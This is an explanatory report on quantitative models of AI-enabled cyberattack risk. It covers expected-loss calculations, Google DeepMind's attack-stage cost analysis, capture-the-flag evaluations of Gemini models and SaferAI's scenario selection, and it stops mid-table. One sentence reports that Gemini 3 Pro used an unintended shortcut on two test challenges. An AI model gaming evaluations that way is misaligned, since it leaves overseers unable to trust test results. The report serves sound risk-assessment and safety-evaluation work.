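# Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack risk, 2024 to 2026

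## What these models estimate and who has published them

Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack risk estimate how much more damage cyberattacks would do each year if attackers had access to a given AI system. Before releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, a company measures how well it can hack by the share of practice break-ins it completes. People deciding about the release need to know how many more real break-ins will succeed and what they will cost. Since 2024, a few research groups and the AI developer Google DeepMind have worked on estimating that cost from the test score.

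### The basic calculation

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break this down into four risk factors and multiply them:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

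"Expected" here means the average over a year's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An attack scenario with an expected loss of $10 million a year may cost nothing in nine years out of ten and $100 million in the tenth.

Suppose 200 criminals target small accounting firms. Each attacks ten firms a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. The criminals then get a capable AI system, which makes the work easier and draws in 50 more people. Each attacker now makes 12 attempts a year, 6% of attempts succeed, and the average damage rises to $110,000. The expected loss almost doubles to $19.8 million a year, although none of the four factors has grown by more than a quarter.

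The first figure, $10 million, is the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers have no AI or none that helps them. The extra $9.8 million is the uplift, the change that access to AI causes. "Uplift" can also mean the change in a single factor. Murray and colleagues call it volume uplift when AI allows more attacks, efficacy uplift when it raises the chance of success, and target uplift when it lets attackers reach larger, richer or better-defended victims.

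Uplift figures from different publications are hard to compare, partly because the baselines differ. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked respondents to imagine that AI stopped improving at the time of the survey, which began in July 2025. The second baseline already includes whatever help attackers were getting from AI by then, so the same new system would produce a smaller uplift against it.

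### Describing attacks and attackers

"Probability of success" hides a good deal, because an attack is a series of steps and a failure at any essential one can stop it. The common description of that series is the attack chain, which the US defence company Lockheed Martin divided into seven stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use it as follows:

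1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies possible targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the tools for the attack.
3. Delivery: the tools reach the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker takes advantage of a weakness in the target's systems.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker directs the compromised machines from outside.
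7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

AI can help at more than one of these points, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from a large body of research. Rodriguez and colleagues collected records of misuse from the beginning of the chain to the end. Some people asked an AI system to invent company profiles before an attack, others to make a fraudulent business email more persuasive, and others to pick out the sensitive documents in a large store of files.

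Modellers who need finer detail use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour drawn from real incidents. It separates tactics, which are goals, from techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, a targeted email with a malicious attachment is one technique for the tactic of initial access, meaning a first way into the victim's systems. Murray and colleagues build their modelled attacks from the catalogue's 14 tactics. Attack-chain stages and ATT&CK tactics overlap but do not match one to one, so a finding about a stage does not automatically apply to the tactic with the most similar name.

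In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published a five-tier scale of attackers' operational capacity. It runs from OC1, for amateur attempts, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. Murray and colleagues use the tiers to label their scenarios. They place their ransomware gangs, who lock a company's data and demand payment, at OC3 and one group disrupting infrastructure at OC4. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that RAND devised the scale for attackers who want to steal the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. They made a separate five-tier scale for attacks on other targets, with different assumptions about attackers' resources.

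None of these quantities is known exactly. An expert asked how often a certain attack succeeds can more honestly answer "between 2% and 10%" than "5%". A Bayesian network represents such uncertainty across many linked quantities. It is a diagram in which every variable has a probability distribution and arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. For example, one arrow might run from an AI system's score on a hacking test to the probability that an attacker gets into a company's systems, and another from that probability to the company's yearly loss. If a new AI system scores higher, the distributions for both the probability and the loss shift. A score used as evidence for the value of a risk factor is called a risk indicator. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, favour these networks because they can combine different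 kinds of evidence and be updated as new evidence arrives.

### Why a capability threshold is not enough

AI developers mostly manage cyber risk with capability thresholds. A company writes down in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and adds safeguards once a model has one. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that can, on its own, either carry out a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit useful software flaws. Its "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that can, on its own, find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

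Such a finding is a reason to act, but it contains no estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues see the main problem as this: if nobody has measured the risk, nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces it or justify calling the safeguard sufficient. In the accounting firms example, if the developer added a filter that pushed the success rate back from 6% to 5% and changed nothing else, the expected loss would fall from $19.8 million to $16.5 million. Two-thirds of the added damage would remain, because most of it came from extra attackers, extra attempts and costlier successes. A developer who had established only that the model "can help with break-ins" could not work this out.

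Harm also depends on factors outside the AI system, including how attackers behave, which targets they pick and how well those targets defend themselves. For this reason, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score should be used as an input to a risk model, not as its output. An AI system that is very good at something attackers already find easy may change the risk very little. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly object that defenders cannot tell what to buy or change from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise (taking software apart to see how it works).

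Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm "at severe scale" and OpenAI's on what a model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026, in which two new models were tested on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's safety policy no longer contained a cyber category, so the stronger result did not trigger any action under it. Even so, Halstead and Righetti note that, when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards.

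The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepts that a threshold stated as risk would measure the right thing more directly. It defends capability thresholds as easier to measure because estimates of future risk are complex and uncertain. It also concedes that its members' thresholds use terms such as "significant" and "meaningful" uplift, which have no agreed definition.

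The modellers' own advice partly supports this reply. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues calculate harm in dollars, but the lowest trigger they propose for extra safeguards is based on capability. It is any reliable sign that a model can complete the 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. They use the dollar calculation to argue that this trigger matters and to compare ways of releasing a model, and they say the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

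### The publications, 2024 to 2026

RAND's scale of attackers and a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, both published in 2024, laid the groundwork for these models. The template is for a "cyber inability" safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough because it lacks the skills that dangerous attacks would require. It starts from ways harm could occur and works back to tasks for testing the system. Touzet and colleagues consider such safety cases useful but incomplete because they lack estimates of how likely or how large the harm is, and suggest that risk models should supply those estimates.

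Google DeepMind followed in March 2025 with a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, assembled seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages that cost attackers most. They are concerned about cost collapse, a large fall in the cost of a stage that used to be expensive. They compare their method to tracking inflation with a basket of goods, because it updates the set of attacks as real attacks change and measures the cost of each stage as AI improves. They intend the method to produce a score for the change in attackers' costs, and they do not estimate damage to victims.

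In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI took that further step in three linked papers. In the first, Touzet and colleagues review how the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors model risk. They find that mature industries often make modelling compulsory and tie it to international standards, whereas nobody has settled who should model AI risk, who should audit the results and who should see them. They also find that all five sectors require both guarantees that certain unacceptable events will not happen and probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

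The second lesson is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can often give guarantees about a reactor component because it was designed from known principles, but developers train AI systems on data and cannot fully explain the result. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. For estimating probabilities, they sketch a possible division of labour in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The nuclear precedent suggests that such estimates may take time to gain acceptance. The US regulator's first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew such criticism that the regulator partly disowned it four years later, but such calculations are now routine in the industry.

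SaferAI's second paper sets out a general method in six steps: choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the baseline, choose risk indicators, estimate the uplift, and combine the estimates. In the third paper, Murray and colleagues use this method to build nine models of different attacks. Nine cybersecurity specialists supplied estimates for one of these models in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss, and then estimate again. To get more estimates, the team also used simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as particular kinds of specialist. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from each input's distribution, combines the estimates into a distribution for the yearly loss.

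Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, published their report on thresholds in January 2026. They review the developers' existing cyber thresholds, find them weakly tied to evidence, and use phishing as an example to show how a Bayesian network could support better ones. They deliberately do not name a single threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, presents the SaferAI method and the use of Bayesian networks for thresholds as the two current methodological proposals.

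GovAI, a research organisation formerly based in Oxford and now a US non-profit, estimates the damage from cyberattacks. In March 2026 it published *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which gives a worldwide baseline of roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Two reports on single, severe scenarios followed in July. Halstead and Righetti model data-destroying computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. They find one narrow technical obstacle that AI might remove, and estimate the added damage at billions of dollars a year. The other report, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that a $100 billion attack would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, which is four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyberattack on record.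 Unlike the worm report, it finds no single narrow technical obstacle.

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which scores 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Each account received up to 35 points for the threat posed by its user, up to 35 for what the AI could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for part of the rise. The score ranks accounts already banned but does not forecast damage, and a rise in the average score cannot be converted directly into dollars.

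Anterola and colleagues published the broadest dollar estimate of 2026 in July. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then add up the increases that AI causes. They also apply a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and email fraud.

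The $67.9 billion estimate depends on success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers that Anterola and colleagues assumed themselves, and on ten baselines that they adjusted to add up to GovAI's $500 billion. They call this a baseline without AI, although an estimate published in 2026 presumably includes some AI-assisted crime. Every dollar result scales with the $500 billion, so using the low or high end of GovAI's interval would change the $67.9 billion to about $14 billion or $136 billion. They therefore make a strong claim only that, under public access, the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year anywhere in the interval. They take the $1 billion threshold from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk, where it refers to the damage from a single incident. Their own total consists mostly of many small crimes spread over a year, so it could exceed $1 billion without including a single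 catastrophe.

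## Which attack stages cost the most: Google DeepMind's analysis

Attackers spend far more effort on some stages of an attack than on others, so the effect of an AI system depends on which stages it can take over. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify the stages that take the most effort, then tested an AI system on tasks from them. Estimating victims' losses from attackers' costs requires several further assumptions.

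### The cost-collapse argument

Many attacks never happen because they would cost too much. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, can take specialists months, which puts it out of reach for most criminals. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI lies in stages like this, which have long been expensive, slow or beyond less skilled attackers. An AI system that did most of the specialists' work would make the stage cheaper and let more attackers carry it out.

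The study's other example is phishing aimed at particular people. A criminal who wants to fool one accountant has to read up on the accountant's employer, colleagues and habits. An AI system could do that reading for thousands of accountants at a lower cost. Its messages might also succeed more often, but the study measures only the cost.

AI might let beginners carry out attacks that used to be beyond them, which Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift. It might also let skilled groups run more attacks, faster, which the researchers call throughput uplift. They also expect new risks from AI agents that act on their own. In early 2025, they saw mainly gains in speed and scale, and no disruptive change.

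### A basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues model their "basket of cyber goods" on the basket that statisticians price to measure inflation. Their method has four steps:

1. Assemble a basket of typical attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most.
3. Test an AI system on tasks taken from those stages.
4. Combine the results into a cost differential score, which would express how far the system lowers attackers' costs.

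For the first step, they took the more than 12,000 misuse attempts from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the company's unit for tracking hackers, and added a large set of ordinary incident records. They then gave priority to attacks with a high estimated impact and a high likelihood. For the likelihood, they relied on the unit's analysis of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used AI. Seven archetypes came out:

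- Phishing: deceptive messages that persuade people to hand over access or money, as in the 2016 leak of Democratic National Committee emails.
- Malware: harmful software, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.
- Denial of service: flooding a system with traffic until it stops responding, as in the 2016 attack on the internet company Dyn.
- Man-in-the-middle: secretly intercepting communication between two parties. The Superfish adware of 2015 is an example.
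- SQL injection: smuggling commands into a website's database, as in the 2015 theft of data from the British telecoms company TalkTalk.
- Zero-day attack: using a flaw nobody has fixed, as the Stuxnet worm did in 2010.
- Cross-site scripting: planting malicious code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers. Attackers did this to the Roundcube email software in 2024.

SaferAI later reused the list in choosing its own scenarios.

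The comparison with inflation is helpful but loose. The archetypes overlap, because some describe a way in, some a tool and some an effect. Stuxnet, for example, was both malware and a zero-day attack. A price index also weights each good by how much people spend on it, and an index of attack costs would need similar weights for how common each attack is. A basket with fixed quantities also misses substitution. When beef becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and save more than the basket shows. If AI made one kind of attack much cheaper, attackers would likewise switch to it, and the basket would understate how far their costs had fallen. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which should reduce this error, though only after attackers have changed their behaviour.

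### Pricing thirteen historical attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues began the bottleneck analysis with reports from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. From these they listed the likely obstacles for each archetype and how AI might help attackers overcome them. In a denial-of-service attack, for instance, the attacker has to generate enough traffic, get past the target's filters, keep the attack going and stay anonymous. In a zero-day attack, the obstacles include finding the flaw, exploiting it reliably and acting before the software's maker issues a fix. The lists are plausible but contain no quantities.

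To get quantities, the team chose thirteen attacks since 2010 that had done exceptional damage or could have done so. They included attacks with a potential for catastrophic loss of life, large economic damage or espionage between states:

- Critical infrastructure: Stuxnet (2010) and the attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015).
- Destruction and ransomware: WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017) and the attack on Ireland's health service (2021).
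- Espionage: Duqu 2.0 (2015), the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020) and the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft (2023).
- Data breaches: Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017) and Marriott (2018).

Ten offensive security experts from Google, who break into systems to test them, then estimated what it would take to repeat each attack. They all assumed the attacker was a Google cyber expert of median skill working without AI tools. This made the thirteen estimates comparable, regardless of who had carried out the original attacks.

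Each expert assessed two attacks, using a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved at every stage. For each stage, the expert estimated how many days of work it would take one person and any direct expenses, such as hardware. Experts gave their estimates as ranges and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the results.

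Seven attacks had two experts each and six had one. In a final consensus step, the paired experts read each other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. For the other six attacks, a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates.

To compare stages, Rodriguez and colleagues converted days of work to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's resources.

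| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | not given | 11.00% | $16,500 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
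| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Preparing the tools took by far the most effort. It cost $206,700, which pays for about five months of one expert's time at $500,000 a year, while installation took about six days of an expert's time. In large data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly over the stages.

Many criminals earn far less than this salary. A lower salary would reduce every labour cost in the table by the same proportion, so the stages' shares of labour cost would not change. The shares are therefore more useful than the dollar amounts for most purposes.

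The seven average shares appear to cover all thirteen attacks, because they add up to 100.46%, close to the 100% expected, allowing for some rounding or averaging error. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the averages as covering only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. That cannot be right for the shares, because a bottleneck's share is at least 10% by definition, and four of the seven averages are below 10%. The dollar figures might be averages over either group.

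SolarWinds badly distorts one of the two rows for actions on objectives. It was an espionage campaign in which attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software. If the shares cover all thirteen attacks, the two rows imply that this stage accounted for about 97% of the campaign's cost. The implied amount is $6.6 million if the dollar averages also cover all thirteen attacks, or $2.6 million if they cover only the five with a bottleneck at this stage. Without SolarWinds, weaponization's average share rises to about 39%.

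The figures are given to two decimal places, but only one or two experts estimated each attack, and all of them came from the same company. The paper reports averages without the ranges that the experts gave. Rodriguez and colleagues also write that they converted the "initial" estimates of working days, so it is unclear whether the figures include revisions from the consensus step. Weaponization leads by enough that it would still rank first if the estimates were off by a good deal, but the order of exploitation, delivery and command and control might change.

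The choice of hypothetical attacker matters more. The cost-collapse argument is largely about people who cannot do certain stages at all, but the survey describes someone who can do all of them. A beginner may be unable to write reliable attack software at any price they could pay. The table can therefore show how much labour AI might save an expert, but not how many beginners AI would enable to attack.

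### How much a cheaper stage saves

The shares allow a simple calculation that Rodriguez and colleagues do not make themselves. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of each stage by some fraction. The saving on the whole attack is the sum, over all seven stages, of the stage's share multiplied by that fraction:

total saving = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇

Here, s is a stage's share of the original cost, and r is the fraction by which AI reduces that stage's cost. Cutting the cost of weaponization by 90% saves 0.90 × 35.94%, or about 32% of the total. Eliminating the cost of exploitation saves only about 10%. A large advance in one skill can therefore reduce the total cost less than a moderate advance in another.

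The calculation also implies a limit on how much any single advance can lower the total cost. Even if weaponization, reconnaissance and actions on objectives all became free, attackers would still pay more than a quarter of the original cost. Cutting the total to a tenth would require large reductions at almost every stage.

When AI makes one stage cheaper, the bottleneck can also move to another. In an attack with exactly the average shares, a 90% cut in the cost of weaponization would reduce that stage to about 5% of the new total, below the 10% line. Reconnaissance would become the most expensive stage, at 28%. Exploitation and delivery, which started just below the line, would rise to 14% and 12%. A defender who had concentrated on making weaponization harder would have reason to reconsider the other stages. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by the cost they impose on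 attackers at each stage, and defenders would need to repeat that assessment whenever AI changed how costs were divided among the stages.

However, the cost breakdown of an individual attack can differ greatly from the average. In SolarWinds, actions on objectives accounted for about 97% of the cost, so making weaponization free would have saved almost nothing.

The formula assumes that all stages draw on one pool of labour, so a day saved at any stage is equally useful. This assumption fits an expert working alone. In a gang with a specialist for each stage, the slowest specialist limits the number of attacks, even if that person's work is a small part of the total cost, so speeding up everyone else would not produce more attacks.

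Cost is also a poor measure of how likely a stage is to fail. Rodriguez and colleagues explain their approach by describing a bottleneck as a stage where defenders have a good chance of stopping the attack, but in the survey it is a stage that takes at least 10% of the resources. These can be different stages. Sending a deceptive email costs very little, but if most recipients ignore it, most attempts end at delivery.

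### The 50-challenge test and its successors

For the third step, the team selected 50 unpublished challenges from the library of a testing company, Pattern Labs. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Some required the AI system to find and use a flaw in a single machine or service. Others involved avoiding detection or working through a simulated network.

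Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model of the time. It could issue at most 30 commands per attempt. Their paper contains two slightly different sets of results:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved, according to the results section | Solved, according to the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow basic instructions) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
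| Easy (for people with limited experience) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium (several steps) | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard (demanding even for experienced professionals) | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 11 | 12 |

They tested the model with two different sets of supporting software, which might explain the discrepancy, but they do not say so. By either count, the model failed more than three-quarters of the challenges. Across 1,270 attempts, it succeeded 16% of the time.

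Success also varied by skill. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security (staying hidden), 30% at malware development, about 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small mistakes in commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of something that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect it did better at staying hidden partly because those challenges required fewer long sequences of error-free commands.

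Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that tests of AI systems pay too little attention to evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping a foothold). They link these skills mainly to two stages, installation and command and control, which together accounted for less than 10% of the cost in their own survey. So the model they tested did best at a skill that would save attackers little labour. Staying hidden may still matter a great deal because it affects whether an attack succeeds, but a measure of cost mostly leaves out that effect.

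In March 2025, Google DeepMind judged that, overall, Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, gives results for later models on the 12 hard challenges from the same set of 50. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven, but experts who read the transcripts judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

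Better models may not account for all of the improvement from at most one hard challenge solved to eleven. The later tests also gave the models web search and prompted them to plan and revise their plans. Testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has an ability at all, but it shows little about cost, because an attacker who needs 200 attempts has to pay for all of them. Each failure against a real target could also alert the defenders.

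Eleven of the twelve hard challenges had been solved, so the set could no longer measure differences between stronger models. Google DeepMind had expected this and prepared 13 harder challenges with the same outside company. These simulate complete multi-stage attacks and cover all seven archetypes. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from start to finish.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on the eleven hard challenges put it over Google DeepMind's alert threshold. Crossing that threshold means a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level for cyberattacks, its "severe scale" threshold, citing the model's failures on the harder set.

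Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model has stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but, like it, is above the alert threshold and below the critical level. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for an August release, reports the same result. Neither card gives the number of challenges solved, so readers cannot tell how much closer these models came to the critical level.

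Google has since released stronger models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) covers cyber threat models, the critical level, independent testing and a trusted-access programme. Two weeks after the Argon launch, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model, which Google says has state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities.

Irregular has also moved beyond the kind of tests used in 2025. According to its *FrontierCyber*, AI models are saturating many established benchmarks for offensive cyber skills. The company now tests models on real systems with their normal defences running, without planting flaws or telling the model where to look. Success on these systems is better evidence of what an attacker could do, but estimating the cost of an attack also requires a record of the time and money spent.

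### The missing cost differential score

The fourth step of the method was meant to turn test results into a measure of cost. Rodriguez and colleagues produced only a heat map for this step, with attack archetypes and stages coloured by potential cost reduction. It has no numbers and covers six of the seven archetypes, omitting cross-site scripting. Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that its tests should indicate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs on average, but it did not publish an estimate. The 2026 model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash do not include one either.

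Google DeepMind appears to have had most of what it needed to calculate a rough score. According to the November report, the company estimated the cost of each stage and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. Multiplying the two estimates for each stage and adding the results would give the total saving in the formula above. Google DeepMind used the estimates to interpret its tests and to judge how well its safeguards worked. Outsiders can see the conclusion that a model is below the critical level, but not the estimated cost reduction that supports it.

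Test scores do not directly measure how much a model reduces the cost of an attack stage. Solving 40% of the challenges in operational security does not mean a model makes that stage 40% cheaper. The challenges may be easier than the real work or cover only part of it, and a person may have to check everything the model does. A proper estimate of the savings would also subtract the cost of running the model.

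Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without a mode called Deep Think. After accounting for the cost of computing, testers found that the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think, so an attacker choosing on cost would have picked the ordinary version. Even with a great deal of computing, Deep Think showed no sign of higher cyber capability.

Other developers also consider bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk for every member company. It advises developers to find the stages that most hinder attackers and concentrate safeguards there, and to use incident data to understand how AI could reduce the labour or cost of an attack. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

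However, none of the thresholds that the Forum lists for its six large members gives the cost of an attack stage or specifies how large a cost reduction would be too much. Google has estimated costs stage by stage, yet its threshold omits them, so the lack of numbers in another company's threshold is only weak evidence that the company hasn't made its own estimates.

### From lower costs to more attacks

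In a summary of the study, Google DeepMind (2025) argues that AI could lower attackers' costs, which would raise the risk of attacks at greater scale. An effect in that direction is plausible, but its size depends on how attackers respond, which the survey does not cover.

A hypothetical gang spends $1 million a year on ten attacks costing $100,000 each. AI then makes weaponization 90% cheaper, which reduces the cost of an attack to about $68,000. If the gang keeps spending $1 million and nothing else limits it, it can now afford between 14 and 15 attacks, an increase of almost half. But if it has only enough negotiators to deal with ten victims a year, it still carries out ten attacks and keeps the savings.

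How attackers choose targets also matters. A criminal out for profit will attack if the expected takings exceed the cost. If the cost of an attack falls from $100,000 to $68,000, a company with expected takings of $80,000 becomes a worthwhile target, while one with expected takings of $200,000 already was. The number of additional attacks depends on how many potential victims fall between the old cost and the new one, which could be a handful or a great many. An intelligence service with a fixed mission may not make this calculation. It might respond to cheaper attacks by pursuing more targets or by working more carefully on the same ones.

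The survey cannot show what proportion of attacks succeed, or how that proportion changes when attackers have AI, because all thirteen attacks in it were serious incidents and it includes no comparable attempts that failed. Defenders can use AI too, and if it helps them find and fix flaws faster, an attack could become easier to prepare but less likely to succeed.

The damage an attack does depends on what the victim loses, how long its systems are down and who relies on them, not on the attacker's costs. If lower costs draw in many beginners who attack small businesses, the number of attacks could rise while the average damage per attack falls.

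A cost differential score would therefore be an input to the four-factor calculation of expected loss, and someone would still have to estimate how each factor changes with it. SaferAI's modellers estimate AI's effect on each factor directly rather than through cost, and for the chance of success they do so tactic by tactic.

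## How attack scenarios are chosen

Modellers pick particular kinds of attack and estimate the four risk factors separately for each, because nobody can sensibly estimate the number of attackers or the damage per success for cyberattacks in general. For example, far more people can send a fake invoice than can shut down a power company, but the fake invoice does far less damage. Every model takes a lot of expert time, so modellers can build only a few. But Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in SaferAI's second paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that the set must represent enough of the total risk to help people decide whether to develop or release an AI system.

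SaferAI measures harm only in US dollars, so that all its scenarios share a unit. Cyberattacks can also cause distress, ruin reputations, and injure or kill people. The models include these harms only to the extent that they have an economic cost.

### Actor, target and vector

Murray and colleagues considered describing each attack by five features: the attacker, the target, the method, the aim and the strength of the target's defences. They kept the first three, which they call actor, target and vector, reasoning that the target largely determines the defences and that the actor and vector together determine the aim. The actor and vector do not always determine the aim, since a gang that floods a bank's website with traffic may want a ransom or may just want the site down.

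SaferAI classified actors using RAND's five tiers, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full definitions. The lowest tier is one person spending several days and up to $1,000, and the highest is the equivalent of 1,000 specialists spending years and up to $1 billion. The tiers describe operations rather than the people who run them, and a state agency can run cheap operations as well as expensive ones. SaferAI uses "OC3 actor" to mean one whose operations reach OC3 at most. RAND's OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, but none of SaferAI's scenarios involves one.

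For targets, the team started from the official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors. They grouped sectors that attackers could enter in similar ways, that attract attackers with similar aims, and whose disruption would have similar effects:

- Financially attractive and data-rich: financial services, healthcare, commercial facilities and information technology.
- Espionage and state interest: the defence industry, government facilities and communications.
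- Critical infrastructure that relies heavily on control systems: energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing.
- Logistics and national mobility: transport and emergency services.

To choose attack vectors, Murray and colleagues began with the seven attack types in Google DeepMind's basket, but several of these cover only part of an attack. Phishing, for example, gets an attacker in, but the damage differs greatly depending on whether invoice fraud, data theft or ransomware follows. They therefore worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller sequences. In one, a gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

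The methodology paper gives 560 possible combinations, which matches the product of five tiers, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven attack types. Grouping the sectors into four types reduces the total to 140, still far too many to model in detail.

### The four filters

The team combined actors with targets, added vectors, and then narrowed the list using four filters:

- Historical prevalence: they favoured attacks that have happened often, such as ransomware attacks on companies.
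- Realism: they removed implausible combinations, such as hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure.
- Expected uplift: they kept an attack only if they expected AI to make it noticeably more likely to succeed, more frequent or more usable against well-defended targets. The espionage scenario, for instance, centres on polymorphic malware, which keeps rewriting parts of its own code. AI could make new versions easier to produce.
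- Removal of duplicates: they dropped scenarios that were very similar to others. For example, a ransomware attack on a 100-person clinic would involve much the same steps as one on a 100-person law firm, so a single model could cover both.

Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped revise the list over several rounds. The filters have no numerical cut-offs, so another team could start from the same 560 combinations and choose a different nine. SaferAI also made some exceptions to the prevalence filter. Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that they included "a few novel aspects" to make the set more diverse.

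### The nine scenarios

The table below lists the resources that SaferAI assigns to attackers up to OC3. For OC4 and OC5, SaferAI refers to RAND's tiers, so the table lists the upper end of RAND's definitions.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
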